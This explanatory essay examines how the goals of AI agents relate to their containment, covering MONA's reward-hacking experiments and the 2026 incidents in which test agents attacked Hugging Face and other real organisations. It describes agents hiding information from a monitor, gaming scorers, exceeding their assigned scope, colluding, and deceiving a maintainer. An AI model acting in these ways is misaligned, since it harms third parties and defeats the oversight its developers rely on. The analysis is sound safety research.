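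The remedy didn't work on a simulated news site much like the one researchers later used to test path-specific objectives. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further. Only recommenders that were more than 60% accurate caused this extra drift. Less accurate ones caused less drift than recommenders trained in the ordinary way, so a test on a weak system could have missed the problem.

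The experiments used tiny models in environments that the researchers had designed to reward non-myopic behaviour. They show that a myopic objective can produce such behaviour, but give little idea of how often this happens in large systems.

### Approval in place of later reward

Most useful tasks take several steps, so a purely short-sighted agent can't do much. The method in *MONA* has an overseer judge how useful each action will be for the rest of the task, and rewards the agent for it immediately. An ordinary agent maximises

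*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …,

where *r*₁ is the current step's reward and γ makes later rewards count for less. The myopic agent maximises only *I* + *A*, where *I* is the immediate reward and *A* is the overseer's approval. It can still learn to carry out a long plan, provided each step looks good to the overseer in advance.

Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps. They compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same supervision for both. Only ordinary reinforcement learning counted later rewards towards earlier actions.

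In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote the program. Another model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered everything the program should do. The reward depended on how many of these tests the program passed. The researchers prompted the agent to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement during training.

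With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same. Its programs earned high rewards but did badly on separate tests that the agent hadn't written. The myopic agent earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Across ten runs of each method, both kinds of agent tried writing trivial tests during training, but only the ordinary agent learned to rely on them.

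The second environment did include a barrier. The agent rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

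Both agents almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalties, but the ordinary agent still made more correct decisions than it could have made without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant's annual income exceeded their expenses by 355 dollars. When the applicant was listed as Welsh, the agent described this as a favourable ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the agent warned of very little disposable income.

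The researchers also changed the nationality on other applications without changing the correct decision. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the myopic agent's hardly changed. Before this change, the myopic agent had done about as well as an agent could without using nationality. Both agents faced the same barrier, but only the ordinary agent gained from getting information past it, because its first step was rewarded when the second step succeeded.

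The third environment was a small grid with two blocks and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into the hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in, but the agent could put one block in front of the camera and then push both into the hole. Taking the intended route in 10 steps would earn 0.90 points, while doing the trick in 25 would earn 1.75. The ordinary agent learned the trick. The myopic agent lost 0.01 for moving a block towards the camera and gained no extra approval, because the researchers had calculated the approval from the intended plan.

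They also varied how many steps ahead this agent optimised. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera, but when the approval was less accurate, it needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with quite inaccurate approval, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent did well without blocking the camera. Outside a simple grid, developers would have to find such a horizon without knowing beforehand every trick the agent could use.

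### When the approval depends on outcomes

The myopic agent's objective stays narrow only if the approval it receives doesn't depend on what actually happens after it acts. In a variation on the loan task, *MONA* replaced the overseer's judgement with a measured result. A second model, which was no longer being trained, made the loan decision from the agent's summary, and the agent's approval was based on how good that decision was.

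The agent was still optimising a single step, but it again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It couldn't coordinate with its own later decisions, but it could learn how the second model would respond. A measured result also improves when the agent finds a trick that nobody expected, whereas an overseer's forecast improves only if the overseer expects the action to help.

The loan task is the closest later result to the work by Krueger and colleagues, whose experiments used a selection procedure that rewarded learners for long-run success. In the loan task, information about the next decision entered through the reward itself. The agent's optimiser still looked only one step ahead in both cases, so a developer who checked only how far ahead it looked would have missed the problem.

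The agent can also still use tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, for example, it could write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. It also has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad action is good. The researchers suggest making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and combining the method with better oversight.

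They also warn that the method can reduce performance, because the overseer won't approve a good plan that looks bad. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later admired. For systems like those of early 2025, they recommend monitoring for reward hacking before using this method.

### Sandboxes with capable agents inside

Changing an agent's reward does not change the barrier that contains it, which other experiments test. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether AI agents can break out of their sandboxes. It measures whether an agent can escape, not whether it would try to during ordinary work.

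The following month, the institute reported on a sandbox that contained more information than its builders intended. Researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on their own research platform and took some precautions to hide where it was running. According to AISI, the agent still identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

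An agent can learn all this without affecting anything outside, so the result shows a failure of isolation but not necessarily of containment. The failure still matters for safety tests, because an agent that knows who is running it may more easily recognise when it is being tested.

A later test, called Zero Energy, used a simulated company network with no internet access and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

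The researchers gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, so the results are weaker evidence about whether the models can break in from outside the network. The mistake also shows that even specialists can misconfigure a test environment. The models attacked the network they had been asked to attack, so their success shows ability, not that they exceeded their task.

### Out-of-scope attacks in a full simulation

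In July 2026, AISI announced that every model it had tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least sometimes, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). By the institute's definition, a model cheats when it pursues its goal by doing something expressly forbidden or outside the scope of the task. The rate of attempted cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%.

Researchers can study such behaviour safely if everything the agent might attack is simulated. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes one such test, which the institute ran before the model's public release. Other language models generated the whole environment, including the apparent internet, so the agent's actions had no effect on real systems. The testers switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity, to see what the model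 would attempt without them.

The prompts asked the models only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on.

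The testers then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the model to a list of local systems. According to Help Net Security, it still sometimes completed an attack on a target on the simulated internet. Unclear instructions therefore can't explain all of the attacks.

GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission first, which makes an agent easier to oversee if a person answers. The two older models never asked. In these tests, an automated reply told the model to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that it sometimes treated this as approval and went ahead, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

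The instructions limited which systems the model was supposed to work on, and the simulation limited what it could affect. The model went beyond its assigned systems but affected nothing outside the simulation. The simulation therefore kept people safe, but it did not make the model any more likely to stay within its task. In an exercise that AISI had disclosed earlier, by contrast, agents acted against real people and organisations.

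OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, which seems to contradict the institute's result. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings, although OpenAI did describe them in the system card, its technical document about the model.

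Both results could be correct. The institute drew on earlier incidents to look for a particular kind of failure, while OpenAI used a large set of its own coding tasks. A model could behave better on most tasks and worse in the situations the institute chose. The institute's figures also count only completed attacks, so they may partly reflect the newer model's greater skill. An attack that an older model started and abandoned wouldn't be counted.

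### From the assigned task to the learned goal

The experimenters knew what task they had given GPT-6 Astra, but they had to infer its goal from its behavior, and several explanations would fit. The model might have cared only about completing the evaluation and used the out-of-scope systems as a means. That would be a local goal with an instrumental incentive, like the garden AI's interest in the towns. The model might instead have valued successful attacks for their own sake, or have learned a habit of trying whatever might work without pursuing any stable goal.

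A version of Ward and colleagues' test of intention could help separate these explanations. Researchers could tell the model that it had already passed the evaluation, but leave the other systems within reach. If it stopped attacking them, this would suggest that the attacks had been a means of passing. But the model might not believe the message, or it might stop attacking only because it took the message as a sign to stop work altogether.

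The model may also have suspected that its targets weren't real. AISI considers this the main limitation of its results, according to Help Net Security. A simulation could overstate the danger if a model attacks because it believes nobody can be hurt, or understate it if the model behaves well because it suspects a test. OpenAI also acknowledges that awareness of being evaluated limits what its own tests can show. AISI concluded from the transcripts and the earlier incidents that the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

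Researchers can't reliably infer an agent's goal from its training reward. *MONA* reports that a mistake during work on the loan task reversed the monitor's signal, so that it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out of its summaries and hid it in their tone, although someone who knew only the reward would have expected the agent to mention it. *MONA* suggests that the model's earlier training had already made it unlikely to mention nationality, so it seldom tried the behaviour that would now have earned a reward.

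A myopic reward removes an incentive for multi-step tricks but does not guarantee a myopic agent. *MONA* points out that a model might still pursue such tricks because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training, even if its latest training gave it no reason to.

Running a test more times can reveal rarer failures, but not failures that its scenarios never produce. AISI based its scenarios on incidents that had already happened. In its published conclusions, reported by Help Net Security, it said that finding failures without a precedent is still an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

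## Incidents of 2026: narrow tasks on real systems

Between April and July 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted against real companies and people. None of the three had asked the agents to touch a real organisation. The agents might have cared only about their tasks and used outside systems to complete them, cared about something beyond the task from the start, or thought the real systems were part of the exercise.

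### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through one particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other method, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

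OpenAI intended each agent to work in its own environment, cut off from the internet and the other agents. The agents could install software from an internal store so that they wouldn't have to contact public sites. But they all shared this store, which wasn't designed to keep its users apart, and flaws in it gave them a way onto the internet. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that blocking direct internet access isn't enough if agents can reach a shared service that has a way out. The store broke both isolation, because other agents' messages could reach an agent through it, and containment, because an agent's own actions could get out through it.

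There had been warnings. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the store since May. In late June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but the people on call advised that the tests could continue. On July 4 the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. The crash looks like by-product harm, since there is no sign that any agent was trying to cause it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and restarted the tests on July 7.

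The next day, the agents set up a new message board. About 1,200 of them used it over the following days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers obtained some of the company's internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. METR estimates that about 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were probably all copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

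### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The agents became interested in Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the software they were supposed to break into, because many of their tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in his summary that within four hours the agents found a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. Instead of simply submitting the flags, they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer. Some hoped that records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how it worked.

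The agents attacked a real company largely to get round such a check, but as far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never switched one on. An agent could have submitted the flag it had worked out and received full marks.

METR had AI systems label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
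|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records. METR didn't check these labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

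OpenAI describes the motive differently, saying that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had reported much the same in July. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The disagreement matters to benchmark designers, but it makes little difference to whether the agents had a local goal, because stolen solutions and the scorer's source code would both have been ways to pass the test.

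One of the main coordinating agents hoped that Hugging Face's servers also ran the software that the agents had to break into. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. One would expect this if the attack was only a means to an end, but the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

The agents were wrong about the scorer, but many of them knew they were acting outside the task's boundary. A mistake about the boundary is therefore a poor explanation for this attack. METR found no case of an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, and one agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server.

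### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others, which they would have had no reason to do if each had cared only about its own test result. Some experiments would probably make the agent running them fail, such as trying to shut down the software it was supposed to break into. To run these, coordinators recruited agents that were running out of time. Other agents could use the results after the volunteer had stopped running. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then wrote "Sacrifice rational" after deciding that its own chances were probably close to zero anyway.

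Suppose such an agent has a 5% chance of passing. An experiment would reduce this to zero but raise the chance of each of 200 other agents by one percentage point. The experiment loses 0.05 expected passes if the agent counts only its own result, but gains 200 × 0.01 − 0.05 = 1.95 if it counts everyone's results equally. Hope of a favour in return wouldn't explain choosing the experiment, because an agent that has stopped running can't receive one. METR also found only a few explicit trades of favours.

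The agents may therefore have cared about the whole group's scores. That is a larger domain than OpenAI intended, but it still excludes Hugging Face, so the agents would still give no weight to Hugging Face's losses. But the agent that first proposed a way to send back information about the scorer removed its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

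OpenAI has an explanation that depends less on what the agents valued. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and later found that some had learned to use improvised channels when the tool was switched off. Training had also rewarded the models for getting around obstacles. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a test website, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator privileges on the machine, changed the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the internal model.

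An agent with such habits might join an attack without working out whom it would benefit. This would fit METR's observation that agents often had no clear idea how hacking Hugging Face would help and hoped to find something interesting. But habit alone doesn't easily explain the agents that weighed their own chances against an experiment's value to the group.

A few agents also held back out of concern for people outside. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a second agent objected that this would be social engineering. An agent with only a strictly local goal has no reason for such concern. But this concern seldom changed what the agents did. METR's scan found three to six agents that considered alerting a person about the activity, and none that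 tried.

All of this evidence comes from more than a thousand very long transcripts. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although it was one of the models that took part in the attack. METR says the model often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that the investigators can't rule out deliberate deception. Even an accurate reading would show only what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may not be what caused their behaviour.

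### Real companies mistaken for a simulation

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six runs led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which they had to retrieve a secret from another machine. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environments, both believed this, but a misunderstanding between them had left the machines with an open connection. The models didn't have to break through a barrier, and the prompt set no limits on where they could look.

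In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and attacked it instead. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but didn't stop, and in two of them it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

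Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, expecting a fictional company to install it. Early in the run, it had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the scene. It still believed this when strangers' computers began installing the software.

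Fifteen real systems ran the software within about an hour. One belonged to a security company that the model had no prior information about, so the first harm to that company was a by-product. The company became a means as well when the model used credentials it had collected there to get further into the company's systems.

The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected with the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped.

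An agent that cared only about the flag might also have left a machine that was unlikely to contain the flag, but it would then have kept looking elsewhere. Anthropic says this model stopped pursuing the evaluation's goal. If so, something besides the flag mattered to it, such as harm to real people or what its testers would have wanted.

A mistaken belief can be the main explanation for an attack only if the agent would have held back had it known the truth. A strictly local goal would give it no reason to hold back, because under such a goal real companies matter no more than simulated ones. The explanation therefore assumes that the agent cares about something other than the task. The research model's behaviour supports that assumption, but Opus 4.7's counts against it, at least in the two runs where it didn't convince itself that the company was a legitimate target. Mythos 5 never accepted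 that its targets were real, so its run doesn't show what it would have done if it had.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That is only partly reassuring, because the garden AI also has no goal of its own and still dismantles the towns. Anthropic does say that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal, whatever the model believed. For example, it tried to raise money for a phone number so that it could get the email address it needed for an account with the registry.

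The newest of the three models behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from this because the models faced different exercises and evidence, and each incident could have been due to chance.

### A deliberately open connection

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. The testers knew there was no barrier between the agents and the public internet, and they relied on the agents not to misuse the connection.

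From 25 to 28 July, AISI gave agents based on several models a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to an AISI blog post quoted by Cyber Daily. There were 19 such actions. (AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, gives the same total but counts two challenges.) None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

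Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts don't show how much more likely one model is to misbehave than the other, because the models may have had different numbers of runs and a single run can include several actions.

*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that, during a cyber test, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents were trying to complete the challenge and that the AI Security Institute hadn't expected behaviour this serious. If the code was meant to help with the challenge, the path from the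 agents' decision to their goal ran through the outside world, and the maintainer was on that path, like the technician in the earlier thermostat example.

The testers hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, according to Out-Law, which also reports the institute's list of five factors that may have contributed. An agent could reasonably have taken internet access as permission to look things up, or even to probe other computers. It is harder to see how an agent could have taken that access as permission to invent people and deceive a stranger, unless it thought the stranger was simulated too. Clearer instructions might not have been enough, since they didn't always stop GPT-6 Astra in AISI's later simulation.

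### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different responses if something about the test changes:

| Change | Agent cares only about the task | Agent values something outside, such as successful attacks | Agent thinks the outside is part of the exercise but cares about real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns that it has already passed | Stops | May continue | Stops |
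| It learns that its targets are real | Continues | May continue | Stops |

The first change is the test suggested earlier for GPT-6 Astra, and the second can show whether a mistake was responsible. To tell all three explanations apart, researchers would have to make both changes. They would also have to repeat the tests many times, because copies of the same model behaved differently.

The incidents included accidental versions of the second change, but none included the first. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company, but the research model stopped. Most of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, although many of them wrote that it was outside their task. Of the three explanations, a local goal with an open route to the outside fits that attack best, provided the domain can include other agents' tests.

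Researchers could still try both changes with GPT-5.6 Sol. The internal model is harder to study because OpenAI deactivated it after the incident, and METR couldn't question it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

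Training data would help to distinguish a goal from a habit. A habit should be strongest in situations like the ones where training rewarded it. An agent pursuing a goal should switch from a familiar trick that has stopped working to an unfamiliar one that works better.

In one experiment, OpenAI gave models ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software from Codex, its coding product, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems could fall to less than 1% of its usual level. This is evidence against the idea that the models valued break-ins too highly for instructions to restrain them. It doesn't show whether they came to care about the people outside or simply treated the instructions as part of the task.

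The developers also disagree about what kind of failure these incidents were. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls its models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considers the attack as much a failure of alignment as of security. Anthropic puts more of the blame on the set-up. Each could be right about its own case, since OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, while Anthropic's models used an open connection after being told there wasn't one. But Anthropic's explanation doesn't fit the four Opus 4.7 runs very well, because the model carried on after recognising that the company was real.

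### What the developers changed

OpenAI changed its barriers, its monitoring and its training. It removed the shared software store from the research environment and is closing most routes from there to the internet. High-risk code must now run in a virtual machine behind two independent layers of network controls, so a single flaw shouldn't let an agent out.

Automated monitors also read the reasoning of OpenAI's most capable models during training and evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught the early activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though that is easier to say in hindsight. The June alert reached people who connected it to ExploitGym but let the tests continue, so the new pause rule may matter more than the new monitor.

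The changes to training include more material about unauthorised access and harm to third parties, reward models that penalise misaligned behaviour, and practice in resisting messages from unverified sources. If this works, the models' goals will become less local, because a model that avoids harming third parties has to give them some weight. OpenAI would still need the barriers while it finds out whether the training has worked, but the barriers can't undo what earlier training rewarded.

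Anthropic's response mostly concerns barriers and monitoring, in line with its view of what went wrong. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It plans to monitor evaluations continuously and check its suppliers more rigorously. Anthropic also thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were in scope. It singles out only one behaviour for more training, the effort Mythos 5 put into publishing its software.

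According to Out-Law, AISI declared an incident and ended the tests. AISI later used a simulated internet to test GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour.
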